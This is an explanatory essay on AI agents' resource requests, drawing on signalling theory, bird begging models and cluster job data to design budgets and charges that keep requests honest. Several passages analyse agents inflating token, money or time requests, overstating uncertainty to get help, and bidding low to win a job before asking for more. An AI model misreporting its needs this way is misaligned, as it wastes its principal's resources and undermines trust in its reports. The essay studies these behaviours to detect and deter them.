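# When AI agents ask for more than they need: incentives, verification and budget design

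## Resource requests and why they can mislead

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Every step uses computing power, which providers measure and bill in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads or writes. Suppose a company gives a coding agent 50,000 tokens to fix a bug in its billing software. The agent has used nearly all of them without fixing the bug and must now say how many more it needs, so it asks for 40,000.

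Other jobs are waiting for the same tokens, so the company wants to know whether 40,000 is the right number. Economists would call the company the *principal*, meaning the person, organisation or system that owns the resources and decides how much the agent gets. The *agent* does the task. Its *need* is the amount the task requires, and its *request* is the amount it says it needs when asking for resources. The principal sees the request but usually cannot see the need.

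Allowances of this size are ordinary. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, uses sample allowances of 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. The feature shows the model a running countdown of what remains. Anthropic advises developers to set the allowance from measured past use, so the agent has no say in it. Money caps work in a similar way. In *Budgets*, a worked demonstration for developers, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent $0.10 to write a market brief. The agent paused after spending $0.12, Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, and the finished brief cost $1.83. The new cap was nearly three times the final cost. Nobody had asked the agent what it needed, and an informative request would have been useful.

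The principal can be an AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the term to a supervisor agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. In the software that *Concordat* (2026) describes, an agent that hands work to another also hands over part of its own budget, so granting an inflated request leaves the supervisor with less for everything else.

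### Why the principal cannot simply check

By the time the coding agent asks for more resources, it has read dozens of files and seen several repairs fail, while the principal sees only the amount requested. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons for this kind of information gap. An agent works from a limited window of text that the principal has not read, a model's behavior is hard to predict from its internal parameters, and the principal may see little or none of the reasoning that led to a report.

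The agent's advantage, though, seems to come from what it has read, with little sign of special insight into itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had language models predict their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, and gave a different model the same record. The other model's predictions correlated better with the actual behaviour (0.28 against 0.19). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no sign that models have privileged access to their own workings, but noted that earlier results conflict. Neither experiment was about token needs, but both suggest that a principal who reads the agent's log could learn much of what the agent knows.

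A principal can also pay for its own estimate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that one trial run, costing eleven cents, predicted a coding task's token use under other instructions and settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without any measurement. In an *audit*, the principal pays to check whether a request matched the need.

The principal automatically sees how much an agent used, but that can be far from what the task required. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same problem differed thirtyfold. Success rose a little from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited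 the same files repeatedly. Because usage varies between runs of the same task, need is best understood as the average across runs that waste nothing.

Agents can also use more when they are granted more. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, told agents to work on tasks for a set period. When the period for the same task was sixteen times longer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked about twelve times longer, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 worked only about twice as long. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept. The agents had been told to work for the full period, so the sleeping is not evidence that they tried to hide spare time. It does show that measured use can be a poor guide to need. If the principal grants the coding agent the 40,000 tokens it requested and the meter later reads 39,000, the agent may still have requested twice what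 it needed.

### Tokens, money, time and help

Agents report four main kinds of need, and exaggeration looks different in each. An agent exaggerates when it requests more than its own best estimate of its need in order to receive more.

In the running example, the agent expects to use 20,000 tokens and asks for 40,000. The surplus lets it try more repairs and makes it less likely to run out. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a budget of tokens, or of computing power generally, an internal budget because the agent's own computation consumes it. The paper contrasts this with external budgets, such as money, time and warehouse space, which the agent commits through its actions.

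An agent that expects a purchase or a search to cost $2 but asks for $5 is exaggerating its need. A large reservation does not always indicate exaggeration. In OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026), the controlling software reserves the most that each model response could cost and returns what is left over. The reservation will usually exceed the amount spent, but a fixed rule produces the excess and the agent gains nothing from it.

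An agent that expects a task to take one hour might ask for three, which would give it a later deadline or a longer hold on a machine that others are waiting for.

Uncertainty is the least obvious of the four because reporting it does not look like a request, though it can get the agent a person's attention, a stronger model or a larger budget. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) work out when an agent should hand a decision to a human. If a human check costs *c* and a mistake costs *w*, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*w*. If a mistake costs four times as much as a check, the threshold is 75%. An agent that believes it is 85% likely to be right should then go ahead, because the expected cost of a mistake (0.15 × 4 = 0.6 of a check) is less than the cost of checking. If it reports 70% instead, it gets the human check anyway,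 and the principal pays more for the check than the mistake would cost on average.

The same problem arises wherever an agent can get more resources by expressing doubt. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes a design in which a junior model passes work to a stronger one based on its own uncertainty signals, so a junior model that signalled too much doubt would get help too often. Our coding agent could similarly overstate its uncertainty by giving too wide a range. If it believes the repair will take between 15,000 and 25,000 tokens but says "between 10,000 and 60,000", a cautious principal may grant all 60,000.

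Asking too little is also harmful. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on both asking about every uncertainty, which wastes people's time, and never asking, which produces confident errors. In practice, agents ask often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 12% of the times its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped itself, it was to request missing credentials or access. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary. An agent that does better when nobody reviews its work has an incentive to understate its doubts rather than ask too much.

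### Four causes of a high request

Suppose an efficient repair would take 20,000 tokens and the agent asks for 40,000. The agent may be exaggerating. It may have added a *safety margin*, an amount above its expected need to guard against running out. It may have made an *estimation error*, a wrong report that it gains nothing from. Or it may have correctly forecast that it will use 40,000 tokens because it will do *wasteful work*. The request is the same in all four cases, so the principal needs other evidence to tell them apart.

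| Cause | Agent's own estimate of the tokens it will use | Observation that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 20,000 | The request falls when larger requests stop bringing larger grants |
| Safety margin | 20,000 | The request falls when running out becomes harmless, for instance because a top-up is certain |
| Estimation error | 40,000 | The request stays the same whatever depends on it, and falls when the agent sees what past tasks used |
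| Wasteful work | 40,000 | The agent uses all 40,000, but its log shows repetition and a leaner run succeeds on half |

To identify exaggeration, the principal has to change the incentive and keep everything else the same. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) did this for confidence reports by having the same model, with the same evidence and initial confidence, report under different payoffs. If the report changes when only the payoff has changed, the difference is a response to the payoff rather than an honest mistake. A single inflated request in an ordinary deployment provides no such comparison, so a figure that turns out too high proves very little about the agent that gave it.

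An agent can greatly overestimate what it needs without meaning to exaggerate. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long they would take to complete short tasks, when nothing depended on their answers. Two OpenAI models typically overstated the time several-fold, but two smaller open models did not. A principal who treated the OpenAI models' answers as deliberate exaggeration would be punishing them for estimating time poorly.

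Safety margins are hard to separate from exaggeration, because a margin can be honest and still be larger than the principal would choose. If the agent is held responsible for an unfinished repair but the principal pays for unused tokens, the agent has reason to prefer a generous margin. It helps to ask the agent for two estimates, its expected use and the amount that would be enough 95% of the time. Over many tasks, actual use should exceed the second estimate about 5% of the time. If it never does, the margin is too wide, though the principal can't tell why from the count alone.

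Exaggeration depends on what economists call hidden information, where the agent knows something the principal does not. Wasteful work is a problem of hidden action, where the principal cannot see how the agent behaves once it has the job, so a truthful request does not prevent it. The two problems can also combine. An agent that gets 20,000 tokens too many may spend them on needless tests, and its measured usage will then match its request.

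### Begging chicks and parents

Biologists have studied a version of this problem in birds for decades. Parent birds control the food but can't observe a chick's hunger directly, so they judge it by the chick's calls, posture and open mouth. The inside of a canary chick's mouth gets redder the longer the chick goes without food. When experimenters reddened one chick's mouth with food colouring, the parents gave that chick more food, so a false signal of need can get a chick extra food.

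In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection makes offspring want more than it makes parents willing to give. Suppose a worm is worth 3 units of survival to the chick that begs for it and 4 units to its siblings. A parent is equally related to all its young, so selection favours parents that give the worm to the siblings. But the begging chick shares on average only half its genes with a full sibling, so the siblings' 4 units count as only 2 towards passing on its genes. That is less than the 3 it would gain, so selection favours a chick that gets the worm for itself. Parent and chick conflict whenever the chick's gain is between half the siblings' loss and all of it. The range of conflict is wider for half-siblings, who share on average a quarter of their genes.

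This shows that a conflict exists but reveals little about how a family will behave. Godfray (*Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, 1995) reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had produced few testable predictions, and saw more promise in newer formal models of how the conflict is resolved.

For AI agents, the counterpart of relatedness is *shared interest*, the weight an agent puts on the principal's other uses of the resource. A coding agent whose training rewarded only finished repairs may put no weight on other jobs waiting for the same resource. The comparison concerns incentives and assumes nothing about what an AI wants or feels. Selection kept the begging that brought chicks food, even though chicks do not calculate their relatedness to their siblings. Training could likewise favour large requests if agents that make them finish more tasks.

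### When a request carries information

A chick's open mouth and an agent's request for 40,000 tokens are both *signals*, displays or messages by which an informed party can change what another party does. Whether a signal is informative depends on who sends it. Imagine ten coding agents, five with a low need of 20,000 tokens and five with a high need of 40,000. The principal knows these proportions but not which agent is which.

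Suppose first that each agent asks for what it needs and the principal grants it. All the agents finish, using 300,000 tokens in total. If no party could do better by changing its behaviour alone, this arrangement is an *equilibrium*. It is then a *separating equilibrium*, because each level of need produces a different request, so the principal learns exactly what each agent needs.

Now suppose that a low-need agent does better with 40,000 tokens than with 20,000 and loses nothing by asking. All five low-need agents then ask for 40,000, and because the ten requests are identical, the principal can only treat them alike. Granting them all takes 400,000 tokens, which is 100,000 more than the agents need. Granting 20,000 to each leaves the five high-need repairs unfinished, although those five agents told the truth. In both cases, no agent gains by being the only one to ask for less, so the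 situation can persist. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which agents with different needs make the same request. Here, the principal can't learn anything about an agent's need from its request. When there are many levels of need, agents may instead pool in bands, with every agent in a band making the same request, and the principal learns the range that an agent's need falls in.

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on whether the low-need agent would gain by sending a false request. The *cost of cheating* is what an agent would lose by doing so, apart from anything it loses by sending an honest request. Requests stay separate as long as that loss is at least as large as the value of the extra 20,000 tokens to an agent that does not need them.

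## When asking for more than is needed pays

A coding agent has a reason to exaggerate its needs when it and the company place different weights on its repair relative to the company's other jobs. A biological model of begging shows how large the resulting disagreement can be.

### How far apart the two sides are

Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, set out the model using equations that Godfray devised for parents and chicks. A task that receives *z* units of a resource produces a value of *U*(1 − e^(−*cz*)), where *U* is the value of a perfect result and *c* measures how quickly the resource produces value. Each further unit adds less value than the one before. Each unit the principal withholds is worth *G* to it elsewhere.

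The principal counts a fraction γ of the task's value and the full value of what it keeps back. The agent counts the task's full value and a fraction ψ of the value of what the principal keeps back. In a bird family, γ is the parent's relatedness to the chick and ψ is the chick's relatedness to its future siblings.

Each side wants the grant to grow until the next unit costs as much as it adds. The next unit adds *Uc*e^(−*cz*) to the task. The principal counts γ times that amount and gives up *G*, while the agent counts the full amount and gives up only ψ*G*. Setting gain equal to cost for each side gives:

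- principal's best grant = ln(γ*Uc*/*G*) / *c*
- agent's best grant = ln(*Uc*/(ψ*G*)) / *c*
- gap between them = ln(1/(γψ)) / *c*

With Godfray's values of *U* = 1 and *G* = 0.08, and with *c* = 1 and γ = ψ = ½, the principal would like to grant 1.83 units and the agent would like to receive 3.22. The extra 1.39 units raise the value of the task from 0.84 to 0.96 but reduce the value of the principal's other uses by 0.11. The principal counts all of that loss but only half of the 0.12 gain, so it loses by granting the extra units. The agent counts all of the gain and half of the loss, so it gains by receiving them.

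For an AI agent, ψ is its shared interest, and γ measures how much the principal cares about the result the agent is pursuing. If the agent and the principal define success in exactly the same way, γ is 1. γ is lower if, for example, a coding agent was rewarded in training for passing tests but the company cares about only some of those tests.

| Shared interest (ψ) | Agent's best grant | Gap if γ = ½ (principal's best grant 1.83) | Gap if γ = 1 (principal's best grant 2.53) |
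|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.83 | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| 0.25 | 3.91 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 0.69 | 0 |

An agent with no shared interest wants everything the principal has. Increasing shared interest, ψ, narrows the gap more when ψ is low. Raising ψ from 0.1 to 0.25 closes the gap by 0.92 units, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 closes it by only 0.29.

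The gap is also wider for tasks that respond slowly to resources, and halving *c* doubles it. If *c* falls to 0.1, the first unit is worth only 0.05 to a principal with γ = ½, less than the 0.08 it could get elsewhere, so the principal would rather not start the task. The agent (with ψ = ½) would still like about 9.2 units. Some of the sharpest conflicts may therefore be over tasks that the principal should drop.

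Suppose the principal asks the agent for *c*, believes the answer and grants the amount that is best for the principal. An agent that truthfully reports 1 receives 1.83 units. If it reports 0.43 instead, the task looks harder and it receives 2.30. That is the most it can get by misreporting, though it wants 3.22. If it reports an even lower figure, the task looks like a poor use of resources and the principal grants less.

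### Asking for more to avoid running out

So far we have assumed that the agent knows exactly how its results depend on the resources it gets. Usually it doesn't, and this uncertainty gives it a separate reason to ask for more.

Suppose an agent loses *b* for each unit it falls short and *k* for each unit it requests, whether or not it uses them. Requesting one more unit adds a certain penalty of *k* and saves *b* if the need exceeds the request. The agent should therefore keep adding units until the chance of running short has fallen to *k*/*b*. It then asks for the 1 − *k*/*b* quantile of its need, the amount that will be enough in that share of cases. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must decide how many papers to stock before knowing the day's demand.

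The resulting margins can be very large. If the tokens needed per task follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, a few tasks are huge, but most are modest, and about two-thirds need between 18,000 and 136,000 tokens. When the penalty for asking is a fifth of the penalty for running short, the agent requests the 80th percentile, about 116,000 tokens. When it is a fiftieth, the agent requests the 98th percentile, about 390,000 tokens, even though its belief about the task is the same. On average, tasks would use about half of the smaller grant and a fifth of the larger one.

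An agent and its principal can agree on how many tokens a task is likely to need and still want different budgets. Suppose an idle token costs the company a fifth as much as a missing one, so the company would choose a budget of 116,000 tokens. If the agent bears the full cost of a shortage but only a tenth of the cost of idle tokens, it will choose 390,000. An agent that asks for 390,000 and explains that this covers 98% of cases isn't misleading anyone. If it presents the same 390,000 as the amount it expects to use, it is misreporting its need.

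### What people request from computing clusters

People who share large computers have faced this choice for decades. When they submit a job, they state how long it will run or how much memory it will take. If the job exceeds that amount, the system often kills it. The system also records what each job used, so researchers can compare requests with actual use.

Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001), in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, examined about 175,000 jobs on three supercomputers. The machines let short jobs run in gaps in the schedule ahead of longer ones, so a job with a tight estimate could start sooner. Users mostly passed up this advantage. Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and finished normally, a job was about as likely to use a tenth of its requested time as nine-tenths. Mu'alem and Feitelson concluded that users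 were much more strongly motivated to keep a job from being killed than to estimate accurately.

More recent records look similar in some ways. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) describes 44.7 million jobs at a French physics computing centre. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) covers 7,399 jobs monitored on a university cluster of GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) examines the memory limits that Google staff had set by hand.

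| Cluster | Resource | Use compared with request | How often jobs ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three IBM machines, 1996–2000 (Mu'alem and Feitelson) | Run time | Anywhere from almost none to all, about equally often | 4–13% of jobs |
| French physics centre, 2024 (Cochard and Simon) | Run time | Median of about 10% among completed jobs | 1.2% of jobs |
| University GPU cluster, 2024 (Sheinberg and colleagues) | Run time | Request within a factor of two of use for about 20% of jobs | 34% of jobs |
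| Google, limits set by hand (Rzadca and colleagues) | Memory | 40–54% on average | On 1.3–2.5% of the days that jobs ran |

The French figures are close to what the quantile rule would produce. With the lognormal need described above, a request at the 99th percentile would leave 1% of jobs short, and the median job would use about 10% of its allowance. But many other explanations would fit these figures equally well, so the differences between clusters are more informative.

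At the French centre, half of all jobs started within 17 seconds of becoming eligible, so a long request usually had little downside for the user. On the university cluster, the median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several, and overestimating the run time made the wait longer. The quantile rule predicts smaller margins where longer requests have a bigger downside, and far more jobs did hit their time limit on the university cluster. But some of those users let their jobs run to the limit on purpose, either in interactive sessions or because the job had saved its progress.

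In Google's records, jobs with hard memory limits left 60% of their requested memory unused on average, compared with 46% for jobs with soft limits. Under a hard limit, the system kills a task as soon as it exceeds its request, while under a soft limit it does so only if the machine is running low on memory. The milder penalty went with the smaller margin, but staff chose which kind of limit to use, so this was not an experiment. Google also charged teams for the memory they reserved, but this had only a limited effect because running short was so much worse.

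Fear of running out can't fully explain inaccurate estimates. Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004), in *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, removed the threat that jobs would be killed and rewarded users for accuracy. About half of the users improved their estimates, but average accuracy did not improve substantially. If users had known their run times and padded them out of caution, accuracy should have improved a lot, so many seem not to have known them. Users also round heavily. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2006), in *Modeling user runtime estimates*, found that just 20 values accounted for the estimates of about 90% of jobs.

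Google's experience also suggests that staff were padding their requests to compensate for poor information. Its Autopilot software sets memory limits from each job's past use. When 500 jobs switched to it, the average unused share fell from 75% to 20%. In the wider comparison, Autopilot also cut the number of jobs severely affected by memory shortages by a factor of ten. One of its methods weighs the harm of exceeding a limit against the waste of idle memory, much as the agent above weighs *b* against *k*, except that Google chooses the weights.

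Even good forecasts need a margin. In *Duration-Informed Workload Scheduler* (2026), software predicted run times more closely than users did, but its predictions were too short about 20% of the time, compared with 1.4% for users' limits. Adding an hour to each prediction would have cut the shortfalls to under 3% and still left the predictions much closer to the actual run times than users' limits were.

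The harm an inflated request does depends on how quickly the owner can reuse the surplus. When Mu'alem and Feitelson doubled every user's estimate in simulations of the three machines, average response times fell by between 1% and 11%. A job that ended early freed its processors, and the looser estimates gave the scheduler more flexibility. Memory is harder to recover while a job is running. On the French centre's main set of machines, jobs had reserved 95% of the memory and used 50%. The centre therefore lists about 30% more memory than it has, and on the rare occasions when jobs need too much at once, it kills some and restarts them later. An inflated token request likewise does less harm if the company can take back unused tokens at once than if it must hold them until the agent finishes.

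### Where an AI agent's incentive could come from

For an AI agent, a similar incentive could come from its training, the software that runs it or its supplier's contract.

Suppose training rewards an agent for each finished repair and does not penalize it for using tokens. In the terms used above, ψ and *k* are both zero, so no request is too large. To teach the agent to exaggerate, training would also have to let it make requests and give it more when it asks for more. An agent that has only worked with fixed allowances has had no chance to learn that asking for more helps, though it might carry over a habit from elsewhere in its training. Developers can also change the reward to account for the budget, which is the aim of work such as *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026).

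An agent's design can make extra tokens useful no matter how many it already has. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a search method that generally keeps exploring alternatives after it finds a valid answer, until it reaches a hard budget limit. It is hard to say how many tokens such an agent needs for a task, because another attempt might always improve the answer slightly.

An agent has a different incentive to ask for more when running out of budget ends its work. In the tests in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the agent has a time budget and a budget for language model calls, including the calls that run the agent itself. The software stops when either budget runs out. If unfinished work earns nothing, running short is much worse for the agent than asking for more, so under the quantile rule it should ask for a wide margin. Rauba and colleagues point to simulations in which models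 behaved badly when threatened with replacement, but an agent rewarded only for finishing has an incentive to avoid running out even without a drive to preserve itself.

A budget that ends the run when it reaches zero also affects how an agent uses what it has. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent whose budget rises and falls with its gains and losses. The agent has a reason to gamble because it can't lose more than it has, but also a reason to be cautious because it earns nothing after it runs out. An agent with a small budget tends to play safe when many rounds remain and to gamble when few remain. With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

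In one example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it is worth nothing on average, but an agent with $1 can only lose that dollar. With three rounds, choosing gold first leads to an expected final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for choosing silver first. With ten rounds, silver is better. Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) made these choices when they could reason for as long as they needed. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game as well. The researchers offer this as an illustration, not a statistical result.

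The models had no way to ask for more money, so the test does not show that budget pressure inflates requests. It does suggest that a principal can be too strict. If the principal is liable for the other $9 when the golden coin loses, it would be better off with an agent that had no reason to gamble, and a larger budget can remove that reason. A larger penalty for losing would not help, because the agent still can't lose more than it has. The same limit would apply to a fine for overspending if the agent paid it from its remaining budget.

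The company that supplies the agent may also have this incentive. If it bills its customer by the token at a profit, it earns more with every extra token the agent uses. *k* is then negative for the supplier, which earns the most from the largest grant the customer will accept, as long as the agent spends it. The supplier could act on this incentive without telling the agent to lie, by choosing default settings or a version of the model that happened to make larger requests. A supplier with this motive may not act on it, and customers who compare bills give it a reason to hold back.

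### Asking for too little to win the job

Comparing requests can also lead agents to ask for too little. If the principal gives each job to the agent with the lowest request, or turns down any request above a certain size, an agent that asks for what it needs may get nothing. It can do better by asking for less than it needs at first and requesting more later.

Suppose a repair is worth as much to the company as 50,000 tokens spent elsewhere, and the agent expects it to take 70,000. The company would rightly reject an honest request. The agent instead asks for 30,000 tokens, spends them and reports that it needs another 40,000. Since a half-finished repair is worth nothing and the first 30,000 tokens can't be recovered, the company now weighs 40,000 tokens against a repair worth 50,000, and approves the request. Both decisions were reasonable given what the company knew, yet it has spent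 70,000 tokens on a repair worth 50,000. By coming back once, an agent could win approval for a job that needs up to 100,000 tokens, and each further return would raise that limit by another 50,000.

The tactic works best when nobody else can take over the half-finished work. It also works better if the principal doesn't record how first requests compare with final totals. An agent that uses it may well start exaggerating its needs once it has the job, because it no longer risks losing the work to a competitor by asking for more.

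On clusters, a job that saves its progress can legitimately ask for a short slot, start sooner, run until the system kills it and then resume in another slot. Mu'alem and Feitelson estimated that, on one of the three IBM machines, at most about a quarter of the jobs that hit their limit could have been doing this. The approach does little harm as long as a partial run is worth keeping and the owner knows that more requests will follow.

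An overrun is weak evidence that an agent bid low on purpose. If need follows the lognormal distribution used earlier, an agent that honestly requests the median will run short half the time. Choosing the lowest bidder makes overruns more likely, even if every bidder is honest. Suppose three agents make independent, unbiased estimates of the same job, and about two-thirds of such estimates fall between 61% and 165% of the true need. The lowest of the three will typically be about a third too low. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one whose estimate was furthest off.

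To tell deliberate low bids from honest mistakes, the company could assign some jobs without a contest and compare the requests on those jobs with all the bids, including losing ones, on similar contested jobs. Honest agents should ask for about the same on both, while agents that bid low to win should ask for more on the uncontested jobs.

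## How a cost of asking can keep requests honest

A cost for asking can discourage inflated requests, because an agent that would gain little from extra tokens then has less reason to ask for them. Biologists have argued for half a century about whether such costs keep animal signals honest. Their models show how large the cost has to be, and when bearing it leaves everyone worse off.

### Zahavi's handicap principle

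In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi tried to explain why the males of some species carry ornaments, such as the peacock's train, that seem to make survival harder. He proposed that the burden makes the ornament a reliable sign of strength. A weak male would struggle to survive with a huge train, so a female who chooses a male with one is probably choosing a strong male. Zahavi later extended the idea to all signals, arguing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly", and called it the *handicap principle*. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, distinguish several versions of the idea. In one that they describe as weaker, signals are reliable because they are wasteful.

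A peacock's train signals quality, while a chick's begging signals need, and cost would work differently in the two cases. The train is a heavier burden for a weak male than for a strong one. A minute of begging might be the same burden for a hungry chick and a well-fed one, but the hungry chick gains more from the worm. A request for tokens also signals need, so a charge for asking can separate true requests from false ones if it is more than the extra tokens are worth to an agent that doesn't need them and less than they are worth to an agent that does.

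### The Sir Philip Sidney game

The biologist John Maynard Smith turned this reasoning into a simple game in 1991. He named it after a sixteenth-century English statesman who, when wounded in battle, is said to have given his water to another soldier because the other man needed it more.

The principal holds one indivisible resource, which the agent may ask for. Whoever ends up with the resource scores 1, which in biology means certain survival. Without it, the principal scores 1 − *D*, an agent with a high need scores 1 − *H*, and an agent with a low need scores 1 − *L*, where *H* is larger than *L*. Asking lowers the agent's score by *s*, whether or not it gets the resource. Each side also adds a fraction *r* of the other's score to its own, and for relatives *r* is their relatedness. The principal knows how common high need is but can't tell whether this agent has it.

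Requests are honest, and the principal acts on them, when three conditions hold:

- a high-need agent gains by asking: *H* > *s* + *rD*
- a low-need agent loses by asking: *s* + *rD* > *L*
- the principal wants to give to a high-need agent only: *rH* > *D* > *rL*

An agent that asks for the resource and gets it loses *s* + *rD* in total, where *s* is the cost of asking and *rD* is the part of the principal's loss that the agent cares about. The smallest cost of asking that keeps requests honest is *L* − *rD*. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997) point out in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* that this equals what a low-need agent would gain by a successful lie.

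Suppose the resource is worth *H* = 0.9 to a high-need agent and *L* = 0.4 to a low-need agent, the principal loses *D* = 0.3 by giving it up, and the principal and agent each give the other's gains and losses a weight of *r* = ½. The principal wants to give the resource to a high-need agent, because half of 0.9 is more than 0.3, but not to a low-need agent, because half of 0.4 is less than 0.3. If asking has no cost, a low-need agent also asks, because its gain of 0.4 exceeds the 0.15 it counts for the principal's loss, and the principal can't tell the two types apart by their requests. Any cost of asking between 0.25 and 0.75 deters the low-need agent but not the high-need one. If the low-need agent stood to gain only 0.1, which is less than 0.15, it wouldn't ask even at no cost, and requests would be honest.

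### A price for each unit

Most requests are for an amount, so a yes-or-no game leaves out a lot. Godfray's 1991 model lets the chick's need, the strength of its begging and the amount of food all vary continuously. It uses the same equations as the conflict calculation above, where the agent wanted 3.22 units and the principal wanted to grant 1.83.

Eight years later the economists Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson worked out what an honest signal costs in this model. The least needy agent pays nothing. Any other agent pays:

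cost of an honest signal = (1/γ − ψ) × (the principal's loss from granting more than the least needy agent would get)

The formula comes from the gap between the principal's and the agent's stopping points. If each unit is worth *G* to the principal elsewhere, the principal stops granting units when the next one would add less than *G*/γ to the task. The agent keeps asking until the next one would add less than ψ*G*. Charging the agent the difference, (1/γ − ψ)*G* per unit, makes it stop where the principal would.

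With γ = ψ = ½ and *G* = 0.08, the charge is (2 − ½) × 0.08 = 0.12 for each unit above the minimum. The agent already counts 0.04 of the principal's loss per unit, so each extra unit now counts 0.16 against it in total, and it stops asking for more when the next unit is worth less than 0.16 to it. The table applies the charge to three agents whose tasks respond to resources at different rates *c*.

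| Task's response to resources (*c*) | Agent's request if asking is free | Agent's request at 0.12 per unit | Principal's best grant | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (least needy) | 1.44 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.22 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5.05 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 0.16 |

The cost of honest begging in Godfray's model therefore amounts to a constant price per unit requested. The price is constant because every unit the principal gives up is worth the same to it. If larger grants made the principal give up increasingly valuable uses, the price per unit would have to rise with the size of the request.

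The price does not depend on *c*, so the principal can set it without knowing anything about the task. The principal does need to know the resource's value in other uses and how far its own interests diverge from the agent's. In the simplest case, where the two sides define success in the same way (γ = 1) and the agent puts no weight on other jobs (ψ = 0), the right price is *G*, the value of the resource elsewhere.

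A charge that is somewhat wrong can still prevent most over-requesting. Suppose the principal charges 0.12 because it believes ψ is ½, but ψ is really 0.1. An agent with *c* = 1 then requests 2.06 units, which is 0.23 too many. Without a charge, it would request 4.83.

Failing to adjust the price as demand changes is a more serious mistake. If other jobs finish overnight and *G* drops to 0.02, the principal would like to grant that agent 3.22 units (again taking ψ as ½). At the daytime price, the agent asks for only 2.04, so its task gets too little while resources sit idle.

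The same kind of charge also limits safety margins. An agent that is unsure of its need and pays for every unit it requests faces the newsvendor's problem described earlier, so a higher price leads it to request a lower quantile of its possible needs. The principal can set a price that produces the margin it wants if it knows how much running out matters to the agent.

When asking has a cost, a request does not necessarily reveal how hard the task is. An agent with *c* = 0.8 and an agent with *c* = 0.28 would both ask for about 2 units, the first because its task is fairly easy and the second because its task improves too slowly with extra resources to justify their cost. The principal would want to grant each agent that amount, so the ambiguity does not harm the allocation. It would matter if the principal also used requests to plan deadlines or compare agents.

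### The cost of cheating

The agent with *c* = 1 stays honest because each further unit would cost it another 0.12, not because it pays 0.10 for an honest request. Suppose the principal credits every agent with 0.11 before it asks for anything. This agent now ends up 0.01 ahead by making an honest request, but it still asks for 1.83 units because the credit doesn't change the cost of asking for more.

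The *equilibrium cost* is what an honest agent actually pays, and it is separate from the cost of cheating. In 2019, Számadó and colleagues showed that even Godfray's model allows more than one equilibrium cost. Nöldeke and Samuelson had assumed that a signal costs the same whatever the signaller's condition. If the cost can depend on condition, a second rule works, under which the signaller pays a fraction 1 − γψ of what it gains from the extra resource. In our example, the signaller then pays 0.16 instead of 0.10, but the last unit still costs 0.12.

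Mixtures of the two rules also work, so there are infinitely many solutions. In some of them, the honest signaller's cost is negative. With five times the first rule minus four times the second, the agent with *c* = 1 receives about 0.14 for asking, and its best request is still 1.83 units. A principal could not easily copy the second rule because it would have to know the agent's true need to set the charge, which a flat credit like the one above does not require.

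Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalised the result to a wide class of signalling games. They split the effect of signalling on the signaller into separate parts:

- The first part is what the signaller pays when it is honest, which can be positive, zero or negative.
- The second cancels the signaller's gain from asking for slightly more than the receiver wants to give.
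- The third makes sure that the honest request is the signaller's best choice and not its worst.

In games where costs and benefits are added together, as in Godfray's, the first part doesn't affect the other two. Earlier models always produced a positive cost because they assumed that stronger signals have higher costs and that the least needy signaller has none.

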